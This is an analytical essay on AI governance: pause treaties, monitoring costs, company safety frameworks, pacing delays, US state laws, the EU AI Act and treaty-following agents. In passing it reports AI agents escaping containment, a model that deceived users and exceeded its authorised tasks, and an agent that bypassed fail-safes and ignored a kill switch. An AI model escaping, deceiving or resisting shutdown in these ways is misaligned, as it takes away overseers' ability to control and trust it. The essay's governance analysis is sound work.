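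The comparison isn't exact, because Gan's main example pauses at an earlier stage of AI development and has a clear leader. Plan A is designed to let other countries catch up by 2035. That should make the deal more attractive to China, but it also removes the head start that would give a leader time to respond.

Gan also considers two equal countries. In one version, a breakout becomes decisive once a secret project has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4. Each country's window in month $d$ of the pause is

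$$w(d)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left[1+\left(e^{12\gamma}-1\right)e^{-\gamma d}\right].$$

If research speed doubles every year, $\gamma$ is $\ln 2/12$. By month 48, a year before the end of a five-year pause, the window would be about one month. For cooperation to survive that long, monitoring would have to cost less than a sixth of the amount in the main example.

Monitoring may well become cheaper. In the scenario, agreements become more stable once reliable lie detectors make cheating hard to hide. But *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, points out that such tools will be weak when the deal has to start. Governments would have to give up the race first and then rely on future inventions to keep the agreement affordable.

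They could also slow the growth in computing power. Forethought's figures for 2033 to 2040 imply that computing power doubles about once a year in Plan A, half as fast as Gan assumes. At that rate, the window between equal countries in month 48 would be about 3.4 months, and monitoring could cost roughly half as much as originally and still be enough. Scher and colleagues would go further and let the Executive Council limit annual chip production, partly so that no country could stockpile chips before leaving. If computing power stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking, but companies would have fewer chips to run their existing models for customers.

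## Whether dates and thresholds can bind AI developers

A treaty constrains a developer only if other people act on it. A government has to consent to the treaty and write it into national law. The law has to let a regulator stop a training run or a release, and defying the regulator has to leave the developer worse off than complying. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time. In practice they tend to fail together, because a government that regrets joining will probably also be lenient with its own companies.

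### From treaty to developer

States have not yet consented to a limit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The heads of several rival companies backed him, but the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that President Xi dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Later talks between the two governments have produced a dialogue but no limit.

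A treaty can bind a country without binding anyone inside it, so a country's consent alone wouldn't be enough to bind its AI developers. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whose right to consular help it had violated. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the country under international law, but held that American courts could not enforce it unless Congress passed a law. Congress did not, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August. A cap on AI training would almost certainly need an act of Congress too, since enforcing it would require new licences, inspectors and penalties.

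The US government has shown it can take a model off the market quickly. Export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to two models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after they found similar capabilities in it.

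But the administration published few rules for these decisions. A developer could not have known in advance what level of capability would get a model suspended, and a rival government could not have relied on the administration to act the same way again. Export controls were also a poor tool for stopping a company from training its next model, because they regulate who gets access to a technology.

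Penalties are often small compared with what a developer stands to gain. California can fine a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million per violation. Even a company with revenue near that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that expected a forbidden model to earn more than the fine could treat the fine as a business expense. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger deterrent because it takes away the gain.

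### What companies promised in Seoul

With no treaty in place, 16 companies made voluntary commitments that combined a fixed date with risk thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable without safeguards. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

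The date worked fairly well. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already had relatively detailed frameworks by September 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Four more companies joined after the summit, and in March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI produced only a draft by the deadline, promised a revised version within three months and missed that date too. Nobody could penalise xAI, but anyone could see whether a company had published a document, which is probably the main reason the date worked as well as it did.

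Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a company has respected a threshold, because each company sets its own and decides whether a model has reached it. In spring 2025, Google reported that a new Gemini model had passed its early warning level for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter protection against misuse and theft. These cases show that companies sometimes act on their thresholds. But neither company had to give up a release, so the cases provide little evidence of what companies do when respecting a threshold requires a large sacrifice.

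The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came closer to such a test. OpenAI has promised in its safety policy to stop development if a risk becomes "critical", and to resume only once it has stronger safeguards. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved, which may have been a sensible response, but it has not confirmed whether the incident reached the threshold, and no outsider could require it to decide.

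In April 2025 OpenAI had also added a provision that it might loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The 1936 naval treaty contained a similar escape clause, and in both cases the party that wants to use the clause decides whether its condition has been met.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy went further than most by committing the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. The company removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

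That argument has some force, and it resembles the one governments make about their rivals. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the competition was foreseeable. A promise to pause regardless of competitors was valuable only because it would hold when pausing put the company at a disadvantage. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic still went public that month, in a record-breaking stock market debut.

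Anthropic's own directors were best placed to hold it to its promise, but they could also change the policy. California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then. Under that law, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and can be punished if they don't, but they can replace a framework with a weaker one if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

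### Holding models back

Companies sometimes delay models voluntarily. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has also paused some internal training. Its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

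Withholding the model was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that a threshold can bind a company against its interests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived users more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Customers don't want such a product, and after the July incident another escape would have been very damaging. No regulator was applying a published alignment standard that could have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model.

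In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

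Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic's models already write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

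Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei described these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. So Anthropic could drop them at any time without breaking its word. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. In the discussion below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

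METR, an outside evaluator, could check some of this because Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices from inside. But METR cannot enforce the delay, and Mowshowitz noted that companies have withheld some access from such evaluators.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) forecasts that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because research continues in the meantime, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

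Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the research itself. Lifland's forecasts assume that a company applies the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research.

| Wait before a new model may help with capabilities research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
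| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a larger figure with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation delays that AI by 84 days. Häggström thinks even that is hopelessly inadequate. On the same assumptions, waiting 60 to 90 days per generation would delay it by 12 to 18 months, several times Lifland's estimate. Lifland's estimate is probably lower because a company can keep using its previous model, which is already good at research, while it waits.

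While Anthropic waits, its competitors can keep releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, raised this problem in a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, praises the statement for separating preparation for a slowdown from a decision to begin one. People who disagree about the danger could sign it, just as they could accept an if-then commitment.

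Companies can't easily solve this among themselves, because competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law, which exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

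### A speed limit in law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. Two further provisions would work as triggers:

- **A waiting period.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
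- **Capability thresholds.** Once a model reached a set level of capability, the government could block its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

OpenAI's proposal to base limits on perplexity has a similar aim, but Amodei's waiting period has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know where the danger lies. Once a model qualifies, applying the rule is mostly a matter of counting days. The difficulty is the word "significantly". Suppose the law defined it as a 10% gain on some index. Eight successive models, each 9% better than the last, would almost double the score without triggering a wait. Lifland's forecast for the 60 to 90 day rule rests on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement. Drafters could close much of this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

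An inspector would also need to track what a company uses its models for, and would again have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

### Too weak or too dangerous

Many critics think the proposal allows far too much. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place, but their bill has not become law.

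Lifland thinks that developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that the American lead over China is much shorter. He objects that a national speed limit could use up that lead without solving the problem, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. They disagree mainly about this last point. If a year or two of extra care is enough, a domestic law might suffice. Otherwise, only an agreement that includes China would help.

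The AI Futures Project also doubts that the capability thresholds would work. Its researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might continue as before with official approval. The group prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Treaty drafters face the same choice between a measure that tracks the danger and one that is hard to dispute. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies' judgment even less.

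Others think the plan would do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says much about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. His first point has some support, since the government suspended models in June under rules that few people could see. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which would help if officials followed it. The second point is harder to answer, because a law that covers only companies at the frontier spares small firms but would impose its full cost on a newcomer just as it caught up.

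It is also unclear what Anthropic wants. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of the essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted does none of what the essay describes. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

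The draft bill and the essay treat doubt about a model's safety in opposite ways. The bill lets a model go ahead unless the government proves that disaster is close, while the essay's capability thresholds make a model that reaches them wait until its safeguards are good enough. Amodei now says that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities. The FRONTIER Act, already introduced in the House of Representatives, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, which gives Anthropic an early chance to show which approach it supports.

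### What American states require

Congress has passed none of these bills, so the binding American rules come from the states.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
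| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require audits of these companies.

These laws give company promises the legal backing they lacked in Seoul. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a fine in California, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois will be able to check for such breaches. But developers still choose most of what they promise. SB 53 does not let California halt a training run or block a release, and it sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

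The states do use thresholds to decide whom to regulate. SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and it puts heavier duties on those above a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large companies instead of particular models, because thresholds based on training compute soon go out of date. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A revenue test avoids that problem but misses a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models and sells nothing.

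Congress could also override the states. Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Amodei has since written that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Congress instead barred states from setting stricter rules, it could end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

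### Europe moves its dates

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set dates for each group of duties. Only some of those dates have held.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
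| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Their developers were supposed to rely on technical standards that explain how to comply, but the standards were late, and many of the national supervisory authorities were not in place on time either. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed replacing the fixed start date with a conditional one. The rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

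Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both preferred fixed deadlines. They dropped the trigger and made the Commission's latest possible dates the only dates. Companies gained certainty, but the rules can no longer start early, even if the standards are ready.

The old date did force a decision, because the rules would have applied on 2 August 2026, whether or not anyone was ready, if the lawmakers had failed to agree. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* says they gave the matter "utmost priority" for that reason. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The default rule worked as intended in one sense, because it put the burden on those who wanted a change, but they succeeded.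 The process took about eight months and, unlike a change to the starting date of the euro, needed no unanimous vote.

The postponement may have been reasonable, since firms would have paid more to comply with rules that nobody had yet explained, but it changes what companies expect of later deadlines. Suppose preparing on time costs a firm €10 million, while waiting costs nothing if lawmakers postpone the rules and €30 million in rushed work and fines if they don't. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a postponement is above two-thirds. Firms that prepared for August 2026 have learned that they could have waited, and some will remember this when deciding whether to prepare for December 2027.

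Part of the delay's effect will also outlast the new dates. If a company sells a high-risk system before the rules apply, it may continue to sell the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Postponing the rules for stand-alone systems gives companies 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would encourage developers to train as many models as they could before it came into force.

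### The date that held

The duties that matter most to frontier developers survived. They have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission announced on schedule that its AI Office could now use these powers.

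This date held when the others slipped, probably partly because it depended on fewer people. The Commission enforces these rules itself, so it did not have to wait for 27 national authorities. A code of practice that explains how to comply was published in July 2025, two months late but still before the duties began. A treaty drafter could conclude that a date is more likely to hold if the body that has to be ready is also the one that promised to be.

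The EU AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have*. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Of the laws in force, the Act comes closest to what a treaty limit would need.

The law applies only to the European market, however. The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe but can't stop the company from training it in Texas and using it there. A developer can also choose to withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did with a new Llama model in 2024 because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. And if a treaty relied on laws like this one, a parliament could postpone the law without changing the treaty. The state would be in breach, but its developers would be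 free to continue.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. If a general told such an agent to attack a power grid that the treaty protected, the agent would refuse. A state could then show its rivals how its agents were built instead of letting inspectors monitor everything the agents do. This might ease the conflict between transparency and security that often prevents arms control.

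AI agents' refusal to help with forbidden training runs could help enforce limits on training, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. If every capable agent refused, a developer would have to rely on people and older software, which would take longer and involve more potential whistleblowers. That would give others more time to respond, even if it did not prevent the breach.

But the paper covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, which train nearly all the leading models. Rivals would still have to verify that the agents they had examined were the ones in use, and that no others existed. An agent's refusals also restrain its own developer least, because the developer can train them away.

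The agent would also have to interpret the treaty. The paper considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or giving each treaty special rules and an arbitration body. Either could settle an ambiguous clause but would not make an agent reliable. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of this year's incidents an OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and did not respond to a "kill switch", so people had to step in to stop it. Governments have little reason to trust agents with a treaty until developers can get those agents to obey a simple order to stop.
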